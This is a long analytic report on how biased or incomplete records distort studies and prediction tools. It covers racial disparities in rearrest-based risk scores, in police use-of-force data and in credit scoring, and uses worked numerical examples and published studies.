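The two studies are hard to reconcile on violence. Zilka and colleagues found that the Black–white gap grew even for the score that predicts violent arrest, though less than for the score that predicts any arrest. They suspect that drug and driving offenses explain the difference between the two scores. The gap in the violent-arrest score may have grown because they matched people on their whole offense history, including drug crimes. It may also have grown because they took arrest rates from a survey of victims, while Fogliato and colleagues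 took theirs from police files.

Differences in arrest rates between offenses also distort comparisons of individuals. Fogliato and colleagues warn that because police make so few arrests for rape, a tool trained to predict rearrest may rate a sex offender as safer than someone convicted of assault who is equally likely to reoffend.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every variable they have, assuming useful ones will improve it and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail when the model is trained on a biased outcome. Their main example is whether a tool should use a person's neighborhood.

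Imagine two people of the same age with two past arrests each. Police make an arrest for one in five offenses where the first person lives and one in ten where the second lives. Their records suggest that the first committed about 10 offenses and the second about 20, so the first is probably safer to release. Past behavior is an imperfect guide, so suppose they later commit 12 and 16 offenses. Police will then arrest the first about 2.4 times and the second about 1.6 times. A model trained on rearrest learns to raise the risk score of the person in the more heavily policed neighborhood, when a correct prediction of offending would lower it.

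More generally, leaving a variable out of a model gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the model's other variables, that variable rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true outcome, or the other way round. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for mean squared error, in models where the variable changes the score in proportion to its value.

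A variable does harm when the adjustment the model learns and the right adjustment have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. Suppose a model trained on rearrest adds 10 points for living in a heavily policed area, when the right adjustment for offending would be 4. The score is 6 points too high with the variable and 4 points too low without it, so the model does better without it. In models of this kind, their theorem implies that a variable does harm whenever the right adjustment is less than half the one the model learns.

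Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also simulated a population in which behavior and local policing both affect arrests, using formulas given in their supplement. With their settings and no effect of neighborhood on behavior, heavier policing has a covariance (a measure of how much two things vary together) of 0.31 with rearrest and −0.06 with reoffending, among people with equal past arrests. The covariance with reoffending turns positive once the effect of neighborhood on behavior reaches about 0.09, on a scale where 1 would mean that neighborhood determined behavior completely. The model that includes neighborhood doesn't perform as well as the one that leaves it out until that effect reaches about 0.38.

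The supplement also proves that these problems arise only if the error in the recorded outcome is related to a variable in the model. If the error is random and unrelated to those variables, more information helps or, at worst, does nothing.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed area. The researchers trained both on real rearrests, but nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. For instance, they gave a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43% chance of reoffending if the arrest was in a lightly policed area. Under one assumption, the same person's chance was 21% if the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The model without location performed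 better whenever people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, while the model with location performed better when they were sufficiently more likely to.

The real data therefore don't settle whether a tool should use location, because the answer depends on a relationship that the researchers had to assume. The answer may also differ by crime. The Chicago study linked neighborhood conditions to violence, which gives some reason to think that location helps predict violent offending. The case for leaving location out is stronger for drug crimes, because who gets caught depends more on patrols.

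Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did find the effect in health data that contain both outcomes. Hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, and some predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. The researchers trained two models on spending, one with patients' past costs and demographics and one without. At every program size, the model without this information enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care.

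### Checking arrests against other measures

Researchers who want to know how far arrests differ from offending need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on arrests. They have three main ones, each with its own errors.

Victim surveys have long supported the use of arrest data, because the racial makeup of violent offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. But Fogliato and colleagues point out that this overall match can hide large differences between places and types of crime, which can cancel out in the total. The surveys also exclude crimes without a victim who can answer, such as murder and most drug offenses. Victims report the offender's race as they perceived it, and in many burglaries and thefts they never see the offender. Some of the people most exposed to crime, such as those who are homeless or in prison, are not surveyed.

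Self-reports can cover drug crimes, but they depend on honesty. Suppose 1,000 people in a group use drugs and police arrest 20 of them, a rate of 2%. If all 20 admit their drug use in a survey, but only 500 of the other 980 do, the arrest rate among admitted users will be 20 out of 520, or 3.8%. The survey-based rate is too high because people who have been arrested are more willing to admit their drug use. If that difference in willingness is greater in one racial group than another, a false racial gap in arrest rates will appear. Detailed self-report studies that follow the same people over time also mostly cover young people in a few places. One well-known study follows adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, who may not resemble older offenders elsewhere.

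Police files on reported offenses, which Fogliato and colleagues used, are much larger and more detailed, but they leave out the first step toward an arrest, which is someone reporting the offense. That omission could matter a great deal, because most violent crimes involve people of the same race and Black victims seem to report more often. If Black victims reported 50% of simple assaults and white victims 40%, and all offenders were the same race as their victims, 21.5% of assaults by Black offenders would end in arrest (0.50 × 0.43), compared with 22.8% of those by white offenders (0.40 × 0.57). The 14-point difference in the police files would shrink to about one point. These reporting rates are invented, but they show how the police files and the victim surveys could both be right.

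The files have other gaps. Some agencies submit incomplete data, and if an agency leaves out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, its arrest rate will look too high. The files also omit cases that police dismiss as unfounded. Because the files do not identify offenders across incidents, researchers cannot use them to follow one person's offending over time, as they would need to do to correct a reoffending tool.

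None of the three measures can replace a true record of offending. They are most useful where their errors are unlikely to coincide. Surveys of drug users and the Seattle study used different methods, and both found higher arrest rates for Black people who commit drug offenses. For robbery and assault, the evidence is too mixed to support a single national correction.

### Rearrest in recent reviews

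Reviewers have become more critical of rearrest as an outcome, but courts and police still rely on it. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests for racial bias in risk assessment tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. Few researchers had tried to measure how much bias these tests miss as a result.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly accept that the tools have some predictive power, but note that validation studies usually count rearrests or new convictions and seldom discuss how policing affects those counts. They put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as whether a defendant comes to court. Courts record missed hearings directly, which avoids much of the problem, but missed hearings don't measure the risk that someone will commit a violent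 crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) goes further and calls it debatable whether rearrest is an acceptable measure of reoffending.

Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, defend the tools by arguing that an imperfect one is often better than none, since unaided human judgment is also biased and is harder to inspect. They cite a review of 31 direct comparisons in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured judgment. This is a good argument against assuming that judges would do better alone, but a weaker defense of rearrest as a measure of offending, because a tool can beat a judge at predicting rearrest partly by predicting where police will be. Adding police intelligence to arrest data can compound the problem if the intelligence itself is racially biased (*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for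 Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*).

### What perfect data on offending would leave

Perfect data on offending would remove label bias but not any real differences in offending. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* reports that African Americans were 14% of the US population but accounted for 36% of arrests for serious violent crimes in 2019. Like the theory Sampson reassessed, it attributes higher rates of certain violent and property crimes among African Americans partly to concentrated disadvantage. An accurate tool would still give higher average scores to people who grew up with that disadvantage, and so carry forward any injustice that produced it.

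This is why Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, considers the usual responses to racial disparity in risk assessment superficial at best. Critics propose removing inputs that correlate with race, adjusting algorithms to make their predictions equal across races, or giving up algorithms altogether. A judge who made the same prediction without an algorithm would face the same difference in offending.

The court would also have to decide which offenses count. If it predicted any new offense, possessing drugs would count as much as robbing someone. If it predicted only violence, many people with high scores might become low-risk, though their behavior had not changed. With perfect data, the court could see how each group would fare under either rule, but it would still have to judge which harms justify keeping someone in jail.

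## Police records that leave out people who were not stopped

Researchers also use police records to study the police themselves. A record of a stop usually gives the civilian's race and what the officer did next, so researchers can compare how often officers use force against stopped people of different races. But the records leave out people whom officers saw and did not stop. If race affects who gets stopped, the comparison suffers from selection bias, which is error that arises because entry into the data depends on things related to the question. Discrimination in stops can then hide discrimination in the use of force, or even make the group that is discriminated against appear to be favored.

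### A gap that changes direction

Suppose officers have 100 encounters with white civilians and 100 with minority civilians, where an encounter means only that an officer sees the person. In each group, 20 encounters are serious, such as a fight, and 80 are minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters. In the minor ones, they stop all 80 minority civilians but only 20 of the 80 white civilians. Once they have stopped someone, officers use force at the same rates regardless of race, in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the minor ones.

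| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Serious stops | 20 | 20 |
| Minor stops | 20 | 80 |
| Uses of force | 12 | 18 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 18% |
| Force per encounter | 12% | 18% |

If the records don't show how serious each encounter was, an analyst will see force in 30% of stops of white civilians and 18% of stops of minority civilians, and may well conclude that officers are harsher with white people. Per encounter, though, minority civilians were 1.5 times as likely to experience force. The 60 extra minor stops of minority civilians led to six more uses of force, but most were peaceful, so they lowered the group's rate of force per stop.

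If the records did include how serious each stop was, the analyst would find the same rates of force in both groups, 50% in serious stops and 10% in minor ones. She could correctly say that officers do not discriminate once they have stopped someone. But she would still miss the six uses of force against minority civilians whom officers would not have stopped if they had been white.

Neither rate reflects how the encounters came about. If the city sent more officers into minority neighborhoods and encounters with the minority group rose from 100 to 200, its members would experience twice as much force, but every percentage in the table would stay the same.

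### The effect of race on an encounter

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, ask the causal question of whether an officer would have acted differently if a civilian of another race had been in the same encounter, at the same place and time, doing the same thing. They imagine swapping one person for another so they don't have to imagine the same person with a different race. The swap changes everything that comes with race, such as skin tone, dialect and clothing. It doesn't change patrol patterns, so the answer excludes any unfairness in where a city sends its officers.

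They then sort encounters by what the officer would do in each version. The officer would stop some people whatever their race because they look so dangerous, and would not stop others of any race because they look so ordinary. In the remaining encounters, the officer would stop a minority civilian but not a white one or, perhaps in a few cases, the reverse. In the example, officers made 60 of the 100 minority stops because of race. They would have made the other 40, and all 40 white stops, whatever the civilian's race. Comparing the two groups of stops therefore compares different kinds of encounter.

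Researchers usually adjust for such differences with control variables, comparing stops that are alike in location, time of day, the civilian's age and so on. But the most important variable may be missing: the officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which can lead to both a stop and the use of force. The files contain only what the officer wrote down, sometimes with a legal incentive to distort it.

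When an officer stops a minority civilian because of race, the right comparison is with a white civilian who walks past and experiences no force. Police records include only the white civilians whom officers stopped, so even perfect controls would leave the analyst with the wrong comparison for race-based stops.

Knox and colleagues derive a correction for this:

effect of race per minority stop = recorded gap in force + (share of minority stops made because of race × force rate in white stops)

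In the example, the recorded gap is 18% minus 30%, or −12 points. Officers made 60% of minority stops because of race, so the correction adds 60% of 30%, or 18 points, which makes the effect +6 points. Six of the 18 uses of force against minority civilians, or a third, would not have happened if the civilians had been white.

The correction gives a single number for minority stops but only a range for all stops together, because nobody knows how officers would have treated the white civilians they stopped if those civilians had belonged to the minority. The records show 18 uses of force in 100 minority stops, but not how many of them happened in the 40 stops that officers would have made anyway. If all 18 did, the force rate in those stops was 45%. If force was equally common in both kinds of stop, the rate was 18%. The rate for white civilians in such stops is 30%, so belonging to the minority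 could raise it by as much as 15 points or lower it by as much as 12. Averaged over all 140 stops, the effect of race is between 0.9 and 8.6 points, and the true figure is 4.3. The whole range is above zero, whereas the recorded gap is well below zero.

### The New York reanalysis

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, the economist Roland Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some kind of force in interactions with police. Controls for context and behavior reduced the gap but did not remove it. He found no racial difference in police shootings, with or without controls.

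One of his sources was the New York Police Department's records of about 5 million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013. Knox and colleagues reanalyzed these records, looking only at uses of force other than shootings.

| Black and Hispanic civilians, New York, 2003–2013 | Ignoring bias in stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People whom officers handcuffed because of race | about 10,000 | about 56,000 |
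| Share of all uses of force that happened because of race | 10% | 39% |

Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians about 780,000 times in those years, so the two figures in the second row correspond to roughly 75,000 and 307,000 incidents. Fryer's method would not give exactly the same uncorrected figure for handcuffing, because when he studied a particular level of force, he dropped every stop in which officers had used a milder kind. Knox and colleagues kept those stops and counted them as stops without that level of force.

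The corrected figures depend on four assumptions:

- Officers use force only in encounters that they record as stops.
- Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances in which they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as common in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in encounters where they would stop only a minority civilian.
- Among encounters that match on the recorded details, those with minority civilians are otherwise comparable to those with white civilians.

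The second assumption would fail if, for example, police stopped white people in Black neighborhoods on the suspicion that they had come to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues dropped all stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results. The last assumption is the most demanding, and nobody can test it without data on people whom police did not stop. Knox and colleagues do not try to show that it is true. They argue that every study of this kind depends on it, and that the uncorrected figures also depend on the much less believable assumption that police never discriminate in stops.

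The correction also needs the share of minority stops that officers made because of race. The stop records are compatible with any share from zero to just under 100%. Knox and colleagues used 32%, which they calculated from an earlier study of New York by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss. That study compared each racial group's stops with its arrests in the previous year. Knox and colleagues consider 32% cautious, because discrimination probably inflated the earlier arrests too. That is less certain for robbery and assault, since police in the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied made arrests in a smaller share of cases with Black offenders. The correction is proportional to the share, so if the true share were 16%, the 39% in the table would fall to about 25%.

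A count of all encounters would make this guess unnecessary. In the example, an analyst who knew that each group had 100 encounters could calculate the 12% and 18% directly. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras, which photograph passing cars whether or not police pull them over. Researchers could match the license plates to records of traffic stops to see which drivers the police did not stop.

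### What hit rates show about stops

Another way to look for discrimination in stops is the outcome test, which compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or illegal weapons. If the hit rate is lower for minority drivers than for white drivers, officers seem to be searching minority drivers on weaker grounds. The test is appealing because it requires no data on people whom officers left alone.

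What the test tries to detect is a difference in thresholds, meaning how likely an officer must think it is that a driver has contraband before searching. A hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Two groups can therefore have the same threshold and different hit rates, or different thresholds and the same hit rate. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose officers judge each driver's chance of carrying contraband correctly, and search the following people:

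| Thresholds | White drivers searched | Minority drivers searched | Hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for both groups | 100 with a 20% chance, 100 with an 80% chance | 300 with a 20% chance, 100 with an 80% chance | White 50%, minority 35% |
| 20% for white drivers, 10% for minority drivers | 100 with a 20% chance, 100 with an 80% chance | 100 with a 10% chance, 100 with a 90% chance | White 50%, minority 50% |

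In the first row, officers apply the same rule to everyone, but the hit rates suggest discrimination because more of the minority drivers are borderline cases. In the second row, officers search minority drivers on grounds they would consider too weak for a white driver, but the hit rates are equal because half of the minority drivers they search almost certainly have contraband. This offsets the searches of the other half, which mostly find nothing.

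Comparing drivers who looked equally suspicious would solve the problem in the first row, where the hit rates match at each level of suspicion. Goel, Rao and Shroff tried to do this with New York's stop records. They adjusted for much of what officers could see before a stop and still found higher hit rates for white civilians than for Black civilians in similar situations.

Knox and colleagues show that a gap like this implies a minimum share of discriminatory stops. Suppose 6% of stops of white civilians turn up a weapon, compared with 4% of similar stops of Black civilians. If the stops that officers would make regardless of race find a weapon 6% of the time in both groups, the remaining stops of Black civilians must lower the average. Those remaining stops make up a third of all stops of Black civilians if they never find a weapon, and more than a third if they sometimes do. The New York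 hit rates imply a minimum of 34%, close to the 32% from the comparison with arrests.

That agreement gives some support to the corrected figures, but the calculation can be wrong. In the first row of the table, it would imply that at least 30% of the minority searches were discriminatory, when none were. The 34% is therefore only as reliable as the adjustment for what officers saw, which relies on the officers' own reports.

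### When the second decision belongs to someone else

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, object that researchers can sometimes measure discrimination at one stage even if there was discrimination at the stage before. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The prosecutor never met the suspect and knows only what is in the file, so one can imagine changing the suspect's race in the file after the arrest and seeing whether the decision changes. An analyst who has the whole file can estimate the effect of that change by comparing suspects of different races whose files are otherwise the same, even if the officer made the arrest because of race or wrote a slanted report.

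The formal condition is called "subset ignorability". Among arrested people with the same recorded details, race must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if the file described the person as Black, and to what the prosecutor would decide if it described the person as white. This is weaker than assuming the arrests were fair.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which officers were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaved the same way. The method measured the prosecutor's discrimination accurately when it used the full file, no matter how biased the arrests were, but underestimated the discrimination when the officer's report was left out.

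They also applied the method to 25,918 felony arrests from the same county records that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to study location. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black suspects and 50% of white suspects. After adjustment, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black suspects, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The data lacked some evidence, such as forensic results. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of the result, but one as influential as the alleged offense could have.

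In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied to early drafts that had said the formal results held whether one person or two made the decisions. They argue that the condition is very hard to meet when the same officer decides on both the stop and the force. If officers never stop white civilians in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass, force must be exactly as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in encounters where they would stop only a minority civilian. In the invented example those rates are 30% and 10%. If the two groups' encounters also differ in unrecorded ways, the condition can hold only if the resulting errors happen to cancel exactly. Knox and colleagues cite Durlauf and Heckman (2020), who, in a comment on Fryer's article, describe analyzing only people whom police detained as "a classic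 route to selection bias."

They also conceded a point about wording. Their first paper had said that certain causal effects could not be estimated without its assumptions. In the reply, they accept that analysts can always choose other assumptions and say that what matters is whether those are credible.

In the later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a hard case, because it is difficult to imagine changing a civilian's race between an officer's first decision and the second. The two groups are largely answering different questions, so they disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. If the records in the invented example included seriousness, subset ignorability would hold and the estimated effect of race on force after a stop would correctly be zero. The effect over the whole encounter would still be six points per minority stop, which is also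 correct. Without seriousness, the simple comparison gives −12 points, which is wrong for both effects.

A fair decision can also pass on the effects of an earlier unfair one. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly identical rates, but 62% of those they charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's residents. If the arrests were discriminatory, equal charging rates would not correct that.

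### Using differences between officers

Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, found a way to estimate who is missing from police records without counting encounters. They studied arrests instead of stops, and used the fact that some officers make many more arrests than others working the same shifts in the same places.

In the invented example, minority civilians account for half of the encounters but 71% of the stops (100 of 140). If an officer stopped everyone, exactly half of those stops would be of minority civilians. That officer's records would therefore show the racial mix of all encounters, including those that other officers never recorded.

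The most active officers come closest to arresting everyone. Gonçalves and colleagues used records of 134,361 arrests in Chicago (2012–2015) and Seattle (2019–2022) and of the shifts nearly 5,000 officers worked. They calculated each officer's arrests per shift, adjusting for area, time of day and date. Officers who made more arrests had a smaller share of arrests for serious crimes and a smaller share of Black arrestees. Black people made up 56% of all arrestees but about 49% of those arrested by the most active 1% of officers.

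The method treats the 49% as the Black share of potential arrestees, the people whom at least one officer in the data would have arrested. This requires that officers on the same assignment encounter the same potential arrests, and that the most active officers would arrest anyone a colleague would. If both are true, an officer who arrests nearly as many people as the most active ones must have nearly the same racial mix among those arrested. The researchers tested for violations of this pattern and found no statistically significant ones.

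Black people made up 49% of potential arrestees and 56% of actual ones, so they were about 30% more likely to be arrested than others in the same pool. If they had been arrested at the same rate as everyone else, about 24% of their arrests would not have happened. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the recorded gap was 0.55 percentage points. Putting the 24% figure into the formula that Knox and colleagues used adds 24% of 2.3%, or another 0.55 points, which doubles the gap to 1.1 points.

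Other reasonable ways of estimating the behavior of the most active officers give corrected gaps between about 0.8 and 1.6 points, all larger than the recorded one. About two-thirds of the 1.1-point gap remained when the researchers compared people of the same gender, broad age group and type of offense. They take this as a sign that discrimination by officers plays an important part. The comparison doesn't prove this, because it leaves out other things that could affect the use of force, such as how a person behaved during the arrest.

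The definition of the pool is the most debatable part of the method. If the most active officers make many improper arrests, the pool includes people who should not have been arrested. Gonçalves and colleagues calculate that removing any tenth of the pool would leave its Black share between 44% and 55%, still below the 56% among arrestees. But if every officer discriminates in the same way, the pool reflects that discrimination and the correction does not account for it. The pool also excludes people who experienced force but were not arrested, as in 38% of force incidents in Chicago and 20% in Seattle. If the pool were the two cities' whole population, which is 28% Black, the corrected gap would rise to 2.2 points.

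Gonçalves and colleagues also estimated how the same degree of selection would affect Fryer's results on shootings in Houston, where Black people in the records were, if anything, less likely than white people to be shot. The correction shrank that difference in all six estimates but reversed it in only one, and then only slightly. Selection of this size could therefore explain much of the apparent bias against white people, but correcting for it would not reveal a substantial bias against Black people in shootings.

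The correction can be much larger for later decisions in the justice system. In cases from Philadelphia and Miami, courts held Black arrestees in jail before trial about 5 percentage points more often than others. Correcting for the same selection into arrest would raise the gap to 17.5 points. The correction is larger here because the formula multiplies the share of extra arrests by how common the outcome is, and courts jail people before trial far more often than officers use force during an arrest. Both calculations assume that police in those cities select people for arrest much as police in Chicago and Seattle do.

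## Credit scores, missing repayment outcomes and unequal histories

Lenders' files, like police files, are incomplete because of earlier decisions. They contain no repayment outcomes for applicants the lender turned away. Some credit files also contain too little information to predict much, which makes predictions noisier. Even accurate files can carry structural bias, because people's records of paying bills reflect circumstances that began long before they applied for credit.

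### Outcomes that only approved borrowers have

Suppose 1,000 people with the same credit score apply to a bank for a loan. A loan officer approves 600 of them, and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. The bank's records don't show whether the other 400 would have repaid, so the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if those 400 would all have repaid, to 46%, if they would all have defaulted.

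Researchers call outcomes like these selective labels, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. The simplest response, ignoring the rejected applicants and using 10% for everyone, works only if the officer's choices among people with the same score were unrelated to risk. But loan officers try to pick the safer applicants, perhaps by asking how long they have had their jobs. If 25% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the true default rate at that score is 16%, and a model trained on approved loans will underestimate it.

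Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups. If the bank demanded stronger evidence from group B than from group A, the borrowers it approved from group B will tend to default less, even if the two groups of applicants were equally risky.

Lenders use several methods, known as reject inference, to fill in the missing outcomes. Each method needs an assumption that the lender usually cannot confirm from its own records.

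| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | The score works as well for all applicants as for approved ones. |
| Give rejected applicants the default rate of approved applicants with similar files | Nothing outside the file affected both the lender's decision and repayment. |
| Raise that rate by a chosen factor, such as 1.5 | The factor is right. |
| See whether rejected applicants kept up with their other debts | People who fall behind on a car loan, for example, would also have fallen behind on the loan they didn't get. |
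| Compare times when a lender was stricter and more lenient | The lender changed its standards for reasons unrelated to the applicants' risk. |
| Approve a few applicants at random whom the lender would normally reject | There are enough of them to give a reliable estimate. |

If a computer rejects everyone below a cutoff, the second method has no approved applicants below it to copy from, so the lender has to assume that the pattern above the cutoff continues below it. This problem can arise even where the method looks safest, which is when a computer makes every decision from the file and no officer can act on a private impression.

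Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined two of these methods to study American mortgages. They linked 2009–2017 credit records for 50 million people to property records and a marketing database. The records don't list rejections, so the researchers inferred one when a mortgage lender checked someone's credit but no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. The inferred rejections could include some people who changed their minds.

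More than 90% of the applicants had some other loan or credit card, so the researchers recorded whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among approved applicants, this was highly correlated with falling behind on the mortgage. The researchers couldn't check this correlation for rejected applicants, though, and taking on a mortgage may itself make it harder to keep up with a car loan.

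Blattner and Nelson's other method used the Community Reinvestment Act, a law under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and sees three extra defaults, then the default rate among people it would normally have narrowly rejected is about 30%. The method assumes that the examination affects defaults only by making the bank more lenient. From the actual data, they estimated default rates near the approval cutoff of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for other borrowers. Estimating the risk of applicants far below the cutoff required further assumptions about how risk is distributed.

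### How noise turns away good borrowers

Even if a lender knew every repayment outcome, its scores could be more accurate for one group than another. Scores that are right on average can still lead a lender to reject people who would repay.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In both, 600 people have a 5% chance of defaulting and 400 have a 20% chance, for an average of 11%. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is 10% or less. Everyone in A has a full credit file that reveals their risk, so the lender approves the 600 safer applicants. In B, half of the people at each level of risk have thin files, with few accounts or a short history. These files don't contain enough information to separate safer applicants from riskier ones, so all 500 people get the average prediction of 11%.

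That prediction is exactly right for the 500 as a whole, so the score has no average bias. But the lender rejects all 500, including 300 of the safer applicants. It approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A, though the two groups are equally risky.

With a cutoff of 12%, the same noise would help B, because the lender would approve all 500 people with thin files, including the 200 who are high risks. Noise can therefore raise or lower a group's approval rate. It lowers the rate when the people whom the score can't tell apart look, on average, slightly too risky to approve.

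Blattner and Nelson measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who will repay above a randomly chosen person who will default. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

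The gap in accuracy might have come from the scoring formula. American lenders are not allowed to use race in a credit score, so a single formula has to serve everyone, and it might suit the majority best. The researchers tested this by building their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. In one test they trained a separate model for each group, and in another they gave the groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

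Differences in the length and variety of people's credit files and in their past defaults mattered more, accounting for roughly half of the accuracy gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default, which was about twice as common among minority applicants.

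The other half, which is harder to explain, was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, more complete credit files would not make the scores equally accurate across groups.

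The researchers call a problem in the files "data bias", but they note it need not be statistical bias. In this report's terms, it is noise that differs by group.

### What equal precision would change

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that knows how noisy its information is. The less reliable an applicant's score, the more the lender relies on the average for the applicant's group. With a single score, the model reduces to

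estimated quality = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the score's precision. Suppose an applicant's score is 70, the group average is 50 and the lender requires 60. If w is 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. If w is 0.4, the estimate is 58 and the lender rejects it, although the score is the same. Real lenders can't legally use race this way, but they can see whether a file is thin.

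The model's estimate of the typical noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times its estimate for other applicants. The researchers then simulated equally precise scores for both groups, leaving everyone's actual risk unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

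For low-income applicants, the same exercise raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified applicants whom the lender should have rejected. This estimate is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income people. Both results depend on the model's assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions of risk and perfect competition between lenders. They estimate how much applicants would gain from equally precise scores but don't explain how to produce such scores.

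### Unequal repayment histories

Even if credit scores predicted repayment more precisely, people would still differ in how likely they are to repay. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) studied how those differences arise by linking the credit records of over 25 million Americans to census and tax data. Most earlier researchers had to guess people's race from where they lived. The linked records include self-reported race and, for people born between 1978 and 1985, their parents' income and where they grew up.

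By age 25, the average credit score of Black people was already 95 points lower than that of white people, on a scale from 300 to 850. At age 60, the gap was 92 points. Parental income explained only part of the gap. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had scores similar to those of white people whose parents were at the 25th.

Thin files don't seem to be the main reason. About 91% of people had a credit file by age 30, with little difference between groups, and Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for white 30-year-olds. These findings conflict with the mortgage study less than they appear to, because that study covered only mortgage applicants and because two groups can have similar averages even when one has a larger share of people with very few accounts.

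Missed payments explained far more of the gap. The researchers reweighted the records of Black people to match white people's on one set of characteristics after another. Matching missed payments and other signs of trouble, such as bankruptcy, removed 65% of the gap, while matching the age and type of a person's first account removed only 1%. By age 30, 73% of Black people had been at least 90 days late on some account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people. The most common cause was an unpaid bill that had gone to a debt collector, usually for a phone, television, electricity or gas, rather than a loan.

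Differences in income explained only about 15% of the gap between Black and white people in the chance of falling behind on repayments. Bakker and colleagues ranked people by income from 0 to 100 and found that each step up the ranking went with a 0.35-percentage-point lower chance of falling behind. Black people in their twenties ranked about 16 steps below white people on average, so income predicts a gap of about 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 37 points. More detailed income histories raised the explained share to 19%, and adding wealth, for a much smaller sample of about 7,200 people, raised it to 33%.

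The researchers treat these shares as upper limits because they assume that people with higher incomes also tend to have other advantages that help them pay on time. But noise in the income figures could make income look less important than it is. Annual tax records don't show a month without pay, and the same annual income may be unusually low for one person and normal for another. Income after 2008 predicted missed payments before 2008 better than income at the time did, perhaps because later income better reflects long-term resources or other advantages. Even so, a 37-point racial gap remained among people who had earned over $300,000 in each of five years, so a shortage of income is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

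### The effect of childhood place

Where people grew up mattered a great deal to how they handled bills. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved with their families between similar pairs of counties at different ages. If places affect how people handle bills, someone who moves at 5 should end up handling them more like the new county's residents do than someone who moves at 20 would.

Suppose 50% of people who grow up in one county fall behind on a payment as young adults, compared with 40% in another. The estimates imply that spending a whole childhood in the second county instead of the first lowers a person's chance of falling behind by about 5 percentage points, half the difference between the counties. Each year spent in the second county before the mid-twenties lowers it by about 0.2 points, so moving there at age 10 lowers it by about 3 points. A child born after the move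 gets the full 5-point reduction, and someone who moves after about 25 gets none.

The comparison requires the timing of a move to be unrelated to other influences on how the child will later repay, but families don't have to choose their new homes at random. The researchers checked this by comparing siblings, and the estimate barely changed, so lasting differences between families can't explain the result. A change that came with the move could still explain it. If a parent moved for a better job, for instance, the younger child would benefit from that job for longer. Chetty and Hendren, who developed the method, tested for such changes in earlier work on income and found that the effect of place remained.

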